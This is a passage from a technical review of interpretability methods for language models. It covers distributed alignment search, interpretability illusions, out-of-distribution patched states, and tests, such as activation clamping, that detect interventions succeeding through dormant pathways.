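Their conclusion holds with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, $v$ keeps 40 per cent of its effect and so does better than $h_3$. With rescaling, both directions become (0, 2, 1)$/\sqrt{5}$ and must give the same result. The test can discriminate better in GPT-2, where later layers read 768 dimensions of the MLP rather than one, but a failure there still would not prove an illusion.

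Wu and colleagues also see the copying network as an example of one computation with two valid descriptions. In place of $h_1$ and $h_2$, one can use their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. On these axes the output is

$$y = x - x + x,$$

where the sum contributes $x$, the difference contributes $-x$, and $h_3$ contributes the last $x$. None of the three numbers is dormant or disconnected. Injecting along $v$ changes only the first term, which normally cancels against the second. Whether the injection woke a dormant pathway or separated two real signals therefore depends on the choice of axes, and the effects of injections can't settle that choice.

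Makelov and colleagues recognise this alternative but think it unlikely in practice. They argue that every MLP between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction. It would be surprising if all those layers held strong signals that cancelled almost exactly. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because random matrices have had no training that could have produced a useful pair of signals.

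Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Injecting the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets more than nine in ten right. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report scores of around 85 per cent in their own study of the language model Alpaca. They add that a percentage cut in log odds can be misleading, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the log odds by about 50 per cent.

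That example shows a weakness of the measure but doesn't describe GPT-2's behaviour here. Cutting the log odds by 46.7 per cent reduces the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial shift, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with similar effects would change the answer, but one direction in one MLP has little control over what GPT-2 writes.

The objection to Makelov and colleagues' second experiment is stronger. They trained directions to make a larger GPT-2 complete one fact with the answer to another, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction need only produce the donor's answer and probably would not work for any other fact. The experiment therefore gives little support to claims about how the model stores facts.

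### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz approached the problem through the size of the effect, which one can study without deciding what counts as an illusion. Let $\Delta$ be the donor's state minus the recipient's, and let the gradient $w$ record how fast the log odds change as each coordinate changes. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, changing the state by a vector $u$ changes the log odds by $w \cdot u$. Splitting $\Delta$ into a chosen part and the rest gives

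$$w \cdot \Delta = w \cdot P\Delta + w \cdot (I-P)\Delta.$$

The effect of the whole state is the sum of the effects of its two parts. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the other part moves the output in the opposite direction.

By this rule, the rest of Makelov and colleagues' MLP state should have an effect of about −55 per cent, since 46.7 − 54.7 = −8. For the residual stream it should be about −17 per cent. These are estimates, because GPT-2's later layers are not linear.

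The rest of the state need not contain a separate mechanism that opposes the chosen part. Tanyel and Ayvaz show this with a state of two numbers. The donor and the recipient differ only in the first number, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$. The best direction for an injection lies halfway between $\Delta$ and the gradient.

| | Gradient (1, 1): change in state | Effect | Gradient (0, 1): change in state | Effect |
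|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Best direction | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Remainder | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

With gradient (1, 1), the best direction moves the second number by 0.35 even though that number is the same in both runs. The remainder moves it back by the same amount, so its negative effect only undoes a change that the choice of direction introduced. With gradient (0, 1), the output depends only on the number that doesn't change. Injecting the whole state then has no effect, but injecting a part still has an effect of one half. This is Makelov and colleagues' combination of a disconnected part and a dormant one.

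For a single pair of runs, the largest effect that any one direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\right).$$

The effect of the best direction equals that of the whole state only if $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. If all the pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change in the state, the best direction has $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole state.

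Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the readout, the last state before the model computes its output, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the difference between two runs therefore doesn't affect the answer, so a search can find many directions that have a larger effect than the whole difference.

### Changing only the training objective

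When DAS is trained with cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the log odds rise, until the model is nearly certain. Training therefore rewards a larger effect even after the part has matched the whole. To test whether this explains why the part's effect can exceed the whole's, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with several objectives from the same random starting points. They used fourteen language models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and analysed 1168 combinations of model and task.

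The first tests were at the readout, where the correct effect is known. Everything that influences the answer passes through this state, so injecting all of it reproduces the donor's output exactly. With cross-entropy, injecting only the part selected by DAS had a larger effect than injecting the whole state in 1103 of the 1168 cases. The effect was typically between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. Replacing cross-entropy with the squared difference between the log odds after injection and the donor's own log odds brought the median result within 3.0 per cent of the whole-state effect.

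They also tested two other explanations for the excess. One was that the whole state might carry a second feature that works against the first and lowers the reference. Some of their sentence pairs changed a noun as well as its number, for example "senators" to "minister", so they made new pairs that changed only the number. The excess stayed about the same. The other explanation was memorisation of the training examples, which can't account for the excess because it persisted on test prompts with new sentence templates. This makes it less likely that better separation of training and test data would solve the problem.

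Minimising the squared error corrects the size of the effect but doesn't necessarily find the right direction. In the two-number example with gradient (1, 1), the directions (1, 0) and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ both have an effect of exactly 1, so an objective that targets an effect of 1 scores them equally. The donor and recipient differ along (1, 0). Using $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead moves the state by (0.5, 0.5), and half of that movement is along the coordinate that doesn't vary.

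Inside the network, the right target is harder to know because most sites carry only part of the information, and the experimenter has to measure how much. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 18,221 sites in the six smallest models, where each site is one region of the sentence at one layer. With cross-entropy, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state injection at 16,489 of them.

Training with squared error against the donor's full output helped only slightly here. The typical excess was 0.09 times the total effect of changing the input, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. When the target was instead the whole-state effect at each site, the learned effects came close to that value. This is partly true by construction, because the training target was the reference itself. But it does show that directions with the right effect exist, and that training with cross-entropy finds directions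 with larger effects instead.

The excess affects how researchers rank their methods. The benchmark CausalGym scores methods by the size of the effects they produce, and Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the median score of DAS was two to three times that of whole-state injection. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS typically had no higher selectivity than whole-state injection at seven of the nine model sizes.

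### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state injection at the same site. Since some sites matter only in combination, also measure what the site adds when one injects it together with another region of the same layer, and use the larger value.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
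3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also repeat each injection with the attention weights frozen at the recipient's values, to see whether the injection works by changing how much later tokens attend to the site. Their example is a film review that the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B judges. All effects below are multiples of the effect of switching the whole review from one verdict to the other.

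| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | no excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | large excess, mostly through attention |
| readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | large excess, none through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 | no evidence that the network uses the site |

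Injecting only the learned direction makes "cherished" at layer 10 look much more important than "sweet" at layer 2, but injecting the whole state reverses the order. In the network's ordinary computation, "cherished" at that layer contributes little to the verdict, but the learned direction draws extra attention to the word and so increases its influence.

Across the six models, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the summed excess but only 10 per cent of the summed whole-state effect. At 4300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state injection had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04), but the DAS results alone would not have shown that they were different in kind.

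### When the map can take any form

DAS finds effects larger than that of the whole state even though it is restricted to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by replacing the rotation with an arbitrary invertible map, which may bend and stretch the space of hidden states in any way that can be undone. The experimenter maps the state into new coordinates, swaps some of them and maps back.

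They proved that such a map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set (as texts do), that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, and that for each possible answer, every layer has a state that produces it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

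These assumptions allow the map to work like a lookup table. Since each hidden state identifies its input, the map can set the chosen coordinates to whatever value the algorithm requires for that input. After the swap, it can send the combined coordinates to a state that gives the required answer. The match would be perfect but would show nothing about how the network arrives at its answers.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models, using the same name-completion task as Makelov and colleagues. With flexible maps, they reached nearly 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With rotations, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only after it was fully trained.

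The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, so testing on new names would have revealed the problem with these maps. Such tests aren't a complete safeguard, because Tanyel and Ayvaz's excess persisted in similar ones. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that rotations, like the flexible maps, may partly learn the task itself.

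Restricting the map to rotations rules out lookup tables, but the restriction rests on an assumption about how networks store information, which DAS can't confirm. If a network stores a variable along a curve, a rotation may miss it, but a map flexible enough to follow the curve may also create a variable that the network didn't store.

### What whole-state injection can settle

Injecting the whole state involves no search, so its effect can't come from a flexible map or a badly chosen objective. It is most reliable at a bottleneck, such as the readout or all the tokens of one layer together, where it reproduces the donor's output exactly. If injecting part of the state has a larger effect there, it has pushed the output beyond what either run produced.

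The reference is less reliable at a single token. The injected state comes from the donor while the other tokens keep the recipient's values, and the two may be inconsistent. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz injected whole states at the adjective and the verb of a film review, and at two layers the effect on the output was more than 120 per cent of the effect of changing the whole review. The reference can also be too low. If three regions of a sentence each hold a copy of some information, injecting one or two of them may have no effect, although the network uses all three.

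A whole-state effect near zero may mean that no part of the site affects the output, or that the site contains signals that cancel, as in the description of the copying network as $x - x + x$. Whole-state injection changes all the signals together, so it measures only their sum.

The size of an effect also cannot establish whether a direction is the one the network uses. In the copying network, the supposedly illusory direction $v$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as whole-state injection does, so it passes the check. In GPT-2's residual stream, the trained direction has an effect of 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole state, so the check would flag an excess. But Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as faithful because it closely matches the direction the name-copying heads respond to, with a cosine of 0.78, and keeps most of its effect when its unread part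 is removed.

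## States the network never produces, and how to detect their effects

Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 that changed the output by moving the hidden state to values that no ordinary sentence produces. Any partial injection can also create such a state by accident, because it combines parts of two ordinary states that may never occur together.

To see how much a model's predictions depend on one column of a table, statisticians shuffle that column's values between rows and measure the loss of accuracy. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that the shuffled table may describe retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that shuffling misleads when columns depend on each other, because the model must then make predictions for combinations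 of values absent from its training data. Randomising hidden dimensions can likewise give the later layers of a network combinations of values that they never received in training.

### How two natural states make an unnatural one

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows the geometry with a disc. Suppose that the natural states for one class of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. The donor's state lies on the right-hand edge, at $c + (r, 0)$, and the recipient's lies at the top, at $c + (0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the donor and the second from the recipient gives $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

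$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2},$$

which is 41 per cent further out than any natural state.

This is the worst case. If natural states cover the disc evenly and the experimenter pairs them at random, about 9.5 per cent of the mixed states fall outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also prove that swapping coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take separately. Among convex sets, which have no holes or dents, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. Whether a set meets it therefore depends on the choice of axes. For example, a square standing on one corner fails, but passes after a rotation of 45 degrees.

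The theorem determines which states are possible, but not how common they are. Suppose two coordinates are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Every pair of values is possible, but taking the first coordinate from (2, 2) and the second from (−2, −2) gives (2, −2), which practically never occurs. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations, is 2.1 from the mean to (2, 2) and 8.9 from the mean to (2, −2).

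### When randomisation is safe

Let $K$ be the part of the state that a test keeps and $R$ the part that it randomises. If the two parts are statistically independent, then

$$p(K, R) = p(K)\,p(R),$$

and redrawing $R$ from its own distribution leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Over many donors, a keep test then produces the same states as ordinary runs, with the same frequencies.

Mixing coordinates from different states can produce unnatural states even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. If states lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their two coordinates are uncorrelated, but each determines the other except for its sign. Mixed states can lie anywhere from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, while every natural state lies at exactly 1. In the maze agent of Li and colleagues, the canonical modes are uncorrelated by construction, but only across averages over whole loops, and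 the injected states were single points on those loops. The noise in their keep test may therefore have created states that the agent never reaches by itself.

The replacement values must also come from the joint distribution of all the randomised dimensions. Copying them all from one unrelated run meets this requirement, but drawing noise separately for each dimension, or copying each from a different run, destroys the relations between them. $R$ must be independent of anything else that later steps read, such as the states at other tokens or a recurrent agent's current observation.

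The test is also less necessary when the dimensions are independent. In the two-bit network, the keep and remove tests can distinguish the four rules because they create the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which neither the donor run nor the recipient run produces. If the bits had been independent, all four combinations would have occurred in ordinary runs, and an experimenter could have identified the rule by observing them. So when two dimensions carry copies of the same information, finding out which copy the network uses requires some distribution shift.

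Redrawing $R$ from $p(R \mid K)$, the distribution of values that naturally occur with the kept part, would avoid the shift. But in the two-bit network, the redrawn $b$ would always equal $a$, so the keep test would succeed under every rule and could not distinguish between them. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that shuffling a column of a table while preserving its relationship to the other columns changes what the importance score means.

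### Searching for independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for subspaces that nearly satisfy the independence condition. Their method learns a rotation of the hidden state and divides the rotated coordinates into groups. Training adjusts the rotation to shorten the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour within each group of coordinates.

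Suppose a state has three coordinates. The first two hold one of three features, each with its own direction and a variable strength, and the third holds one of two other features. States plotted on the first two coordinates all lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. The first and third coordinates combine unrelated features, so states plotted on them spread over a plane and lie further apart. Short distances to neighbours are therefore a sign of a good grouping of coordinates.

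The link to independence runs through the total correlation,

$$C = \sum_{s} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \dots, X_S),$$

where $X_s$ is the state's value in group $s$ and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. $C$ is zero when the groups are independent. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole state, so lowering the entropies of the separate groups must lower $C$. The connection is approximate, because entropy depends on the logarithms of the distances and Huang and Hahn minimise the distances themselves. They start with small groups and merge any two whose dependence stays above a threshold.

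In GPT-2 small, the method divided the 768 dimensions after layer 9 into 13 groups. Huang and Hahn tested the groups on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They injected one group's values at a time from a sentence whose year ended in 01. One group of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and no other group lowered it by more than 5.4. The method's training used no information about the task. However, Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on five tests of how concentrated the effects were, including this one, so they partly selected the grouping for the kind of result it shows.

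Huang and Hahn argue that their method would not choose a direction like the one Makelov and colleagues found. This is convincing, since such a direction depends strongly on its complement. Their claim that values from different groups can be recombined "more or less freely" without leaving the natural distribution is less secure. Training reduced the dependence between groups but did not remove it, and the merging step compares groups only in pairs. Three bits can be independent in pairs but still dependent as a set, for instance if the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Redrawing any one of them then gives an impossible combination half the time.

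### Harmless and pernicious shifts

Grant and colleagues examined how often three of the usual methods create unnatural states. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average states of two groups of inputs. The second replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, and the third is the variant of DAS that learns how many coordinates to swap. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the first two and a Llama-based model with seven billion parameters for the third.

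Grant and colleagues compared edited states with the natural states that each edit should have reproduced. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline for natural states. They add that this doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings, because many shifts make no difference.

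A shift $v$ is harmless to a layer with weights $W$ if $Wv = 0$, since then $W(h + v) = Wh$. It can also be harmless when later layers depend on a coordinate but not on its exact value. Suppose they use only the sign of $h_2$, and that $h_2$ is normally large when $h_1$ is large. Replacing a large positive $h_2$ with a small positive one while $h_1$ stays large gives a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

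Other shifts are what Grant and colleagues call pernicious, because they activate pathways that stay silent on natural inputs. One of their examples is a network that answers "A" if the sum of three hidden units is positive and "B" otherwise. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs 0 on all four. The difference between the two averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the answer changes to A through a unit that no natural state activates. Adding the same vector to the second B state also gives A, but through the first unit, which the network does use for natural A inputs. A successful edit can therefore use the network's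 normal mechanism on some inputs but not others.

As a check, they moved the first edited state to the nearest point between the two A states, and the network no longer answered A. They take this as confirmation that the shift caused the flip. But that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is also unnatural. It is the average of the two A states, yet the network doesn't answer A there. Moving an edited state into the region between natural states can therefore remove a real effect as well as a spurious one.

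An edit can also have effects that the tested inputs don't reveal. In an extension of the same network, a value from the surrounding context can produce a third answer, C. On natural B states, that value has to exceed 1.25 before the network answers C, but after the first edit 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tests only contexts where the value is below 0.75 will miss the change.

A shift may not matter to someone who only wants to control the network's answer, whichever pathway the edit uses. But a claim about how the network normally reaches its answer fails if the edit uses a different pathway.

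### A coordinate that normally cancels

A shift can mislead without any silent unit. In another example, Grant and colleagues consider a layer with the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4,$$

where the sign of $y$ decides the answer. On every natural input $h_1 = h_2$, so these two coordinates cancel and only the last two affect the answer. The recipient's state is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the donor's is (3, 3, −1, −1).

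| Coordinates from the donor | Mixed state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| all | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
| second only | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| all except the second | (3, 1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| third and fourth | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| first and second | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |

Swapping only the second coordinate flips the output from 1 to −1, just as injecting the whole state does. Swapping all the other coordinates leaves it at 1. By the keep and remove tests, the second coordinate is therefore both sufficient and necessary, although it never influences the answer in ordinary runs. The third and fourth coordinates pass the same two tests. Only injecting the first two coordinates together, which preserves their cancellation, shows that they have no net effect.

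Grant and colleagues think this arrangement is unlikely in trained networks, because two rows of the preceding weight matrix would have to be multiples of each other. It could also arise if the inputs to that matrix vary in only a few directions. The example has the same structure as Wu and colleagues' reading of the copying network as $x - x + x$, and it raises the same dispute over whether a signal that always cancels counts as part of the mechanism.

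Grant and colleagues propose a way to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Their procedure fits a flat surface through the natural states nearest to the edited state, and splits the edit into a part along the surface and a part $v$ that leaves it. It then adds $v$ to other natural states and checks whether the output changes. For the mixed state (1, 3, 1, 1), the nearest state with $h_1 = h_2$ is (2, 2, 1, 1), so $v = (-1, 1, 0, 0)$. Adding $v$ to any natural state lowers $y$ by 2, so the shift counts as harmful. An equally large shift in a coordinate with zero weight would leave $y$ unchanged and count as harmless.

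The procedure can miss states that are unnatural because they lie much too far along a direction in which natural states vary. Such a state may stay on the fitted surface, in which case $v$ is zero.

### Penalising unnatural states during training

Since DAS learns its subspace, one can train it to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues do this by giving each edited state $\hat h$ a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$. The target is the average of natural states that hold the values the edit should produce. If an edit should combine the donor's value of one variable with the recipient's value of another, the experimenter looks for ordinary inputs with that combination. The penalty is

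$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

and training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets its weight.

In the Llama-based model, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A second version of the penalty applies only within the learned subspaces. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial hidden states with two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. With this penalty alone, the earth mover's distance along the meaningful coordinates was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Both methods got more than 99 per cent of swaps right.

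The penalised version did better than the unpenalised one when both were trained on four classes and tested on four others. Across 30 training runs, the size of the shift accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. However, those runs used three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the relation.

The penalty treats all shifts alike, so it may remove harmless ones and leave a small pernicious one in place. Grant and colleagues say that it reduces the risk but does not eliminate hidden pathways. The penalty also needs natural inputs with the right combination of values. The existing data in the Llama experiment contained few of these, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. The target can also be unnatural. If the natural states lie on a circle, their average is its centre, where no natural state occurs.

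### Checks on the edited state

Many researchers leave training unchanged and check afterwards that the edited states look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check for interventions on Google's Gemma 3. The edited states had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the unedited ones, and their lengths differed by no more than about 10 per cent. The edits also shifted the states at the next token by a similar amount but had a very different effect there, so general disruption can't explain the result.

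This is a useful control, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway that exists at only one of the two tokens. The cosine is also insensitive to differences between states when all natural states share a large component. For example, the states (100, 5) and (100, −5) have opposite second coordinates but a cosine of 0.995. In the Gemma study, 90 per cent of the cosines between ordinary states lay between 0.997 and 1, so a value just above 0.99 could be unusual.

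Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) automatically checks whether shifts are harmless or pernicious in reward models, networks that score answers during the training of language models. The software flags edited states with a large Mahalanobis distance, then classes them as harmless if the edit had a small effect and pernicious if it had a large one. But a successful edit through the network's own mechanism should also have a large effect, so if it also causes a harmless shift, the software will wrongly class it as pernicious.

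A more ambitious approach is to learn what natural states look like. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, trained on a language model's hidden states. It can move an edited state back towards the natural ones. Like the other checks, it covers only the state at the point of the edit, not what later layers do with that state.

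### Planting pathways to test the checks

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions used a dormant pathway, or therefore how well these checks work. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding dormant pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

In one task, the models had to choose the right verb after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they had to choose "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". An intervention counted as successful if it changed the model's answer to the donor's.

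Each planted unit sits in a layer after the intervention and computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot \tilde{x} - b),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input to that layer's MLP at the last token and $u$ is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any test prompt. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on all of them, and the model's ordinary answers don't change. If an intervention pushes $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ over the threshold, the unit switches on and pushes the model towards some output.

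Suppose the largest natural value is 2.0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.2. An edit that raises the value to 2.7 exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation. Liu and Chen calibrated an excess of that size to raise the log odds of the donor's answer by about 3. If the log odds would have been −1 without the pathway, they are now about 2, and the intervention succeeds.

They planted 24 units at a time, in four forms:

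- **Silent:** new units that write directly to the output.
- **Hijack:** extra input to one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** extra input to 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** extra input to 128 neurons, each of which stays within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

To label an intervention, Liu and Chen repeated it with the pathways switched off. If the answer no longer matched the donor's, they called the intervention a wrong-mechanism success. They used a broader label, pathway-dominated, when the pathways supplied more than half of the final log odds. In the example above, switching the pathway off changes the log odds from 2 to −1, so both labels apply. If the log odds fell from 5 to 2 instead, the intervention would only be pathway-dominated, because the pathway supplies 3 of the 5 but the answer still matches the donor's without it.

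### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen then propose a test that doesn't need these labels. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they record the range of values at the last token in natural runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They repeat the intervention while forcing every such neuron to stay within its range, one layer after another. If $\text{LD}$ is the log odds after the intervention and $\text{LD}_\Pi$ the log odds with this clamping, the hidden-pathway contribution is

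$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median}_x\,|\text{LD}(x)|}.$$

The score is how much clamping lowers the answer's log odds, divided by the typical size of the log odds in natural runs. If clamping changes the log odds from 2 to −1 and the typical size is 4, the score is 3/4. A shift that doesn't change the activity of later layers scores zero.

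Liu and Chen compared this score with distances measured at the site of the intervention, using only successful interventions. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the lowest and highest average over all models and both tasks.

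| Detector | Some neurons leave their range | All neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the local surface of natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity to the local surface, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to the local surface scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every form of pathway. States that succeeded through a planted pathway were therefore usually closer to natural states than those that succeeded properly. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a pathway, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change.

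This result depends on counting only successful interventions. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and looked for pathway-dominated ones, the same distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance gives some information about whether an edit will set off a pathway, but it is misleading among the edits that work, which are the ones researchers draw conclusions from. Reversing the score wouldn't give a reliable detector either, because on the verb task the distances were close to chance in both Pythia models.

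Clamping did much better when some neurons left their natural ranges, scoring from 0.82 to 1.00. This is partly by design, because clamping a silent unit means holding it at zero, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check.

The in-range pathways are the harder test. On the three larger models, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Moving the later activity towards natural combinations before clamping raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and Qwen's verb task, but to only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task. The same method scored 0.57 on GPT-2's pronoun task. No detector was reliable for every model.

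Individual scores are also rather unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 set-up on another graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The overall pattern is more reliable, because it held across three random seeds for each of the bigger models.

### Searches find the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also used the benchmark to train DAS on models that contained dormant pathways of the first three forms. On the pronoun task, the pathways dominated 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes, depending on the model. On the verb task, they dominated at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but up to 76 per cent in Qwen.

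In a second experiment, they prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which the state varied most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A researcher who saw only the success rate might have concluded that the model also stores gender in the remaining dimensions.

These figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice, since Liu and Chen chose how strongly each pathway affects the answer. They do show why a learned direction needs more scrutiny than random noise. Noise must happen to activate a dormant pathway that produces the donor's behaviour, whereas training on the donor's answer searches for directions that produce that behaviour, including through dormant pathways.

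Grant and colleagues had penalised unnatural states at the site itself, whereas Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers. On the pronoun task, their penalty reduced the share of successes that depended on the first three forms of pathway from at least 98.5 per cent to below 5 per cent. DAS still succeeded on 87 to 89 per cent of examples, compared with 94 to 98 per cent without the penalty. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, where at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. The penalty can steer training towards the model's own mechanism only if the search is free to find that mechanism.

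### How often unmodified models show the problem

Liu and Chen next applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if its score exceeded 1, meaning that clamping removed more support than a typical natural decision has. With whole-state injection, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were suspicious in Qwen.

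The restricted search gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples when only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction were excluded. None of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. Liu and Chen think the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that success outside the expected subspace is not necessarily an illusion.

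Qwen was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on the verb task (about 32 per cent) classed as suspicious. The share was about 30 per cent when Liu and Chen excluded four main directions instead of one. On the pronoun task it was 12 to 14 per cent. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the last token after layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that had moved outside their usual ranges. In this setting, the search succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts on the verb task, so the suspicious cases were about 2 per cent of all attempts. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, they have no label to confirm them.

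A low count is evidence against only the kinds of pathway that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when some neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when all of them stayed within it. The near-zero rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence against pathways that take some neurons out of their range, but almost no evidence about pathways that keep every neuron within it.

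The threshold can also miss a decisive pathway. In the earlier example, clamping reversed the answer but gave a score of only 0.75. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another token. Liu and Chen also examined only every second MLP layer in the two largest models. Clamping may also change what later layers contribute, so the support lost under clamping may not exactly measure what the unusual activity had supplied.

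## Backup heads in GPT-2: how other units compensate

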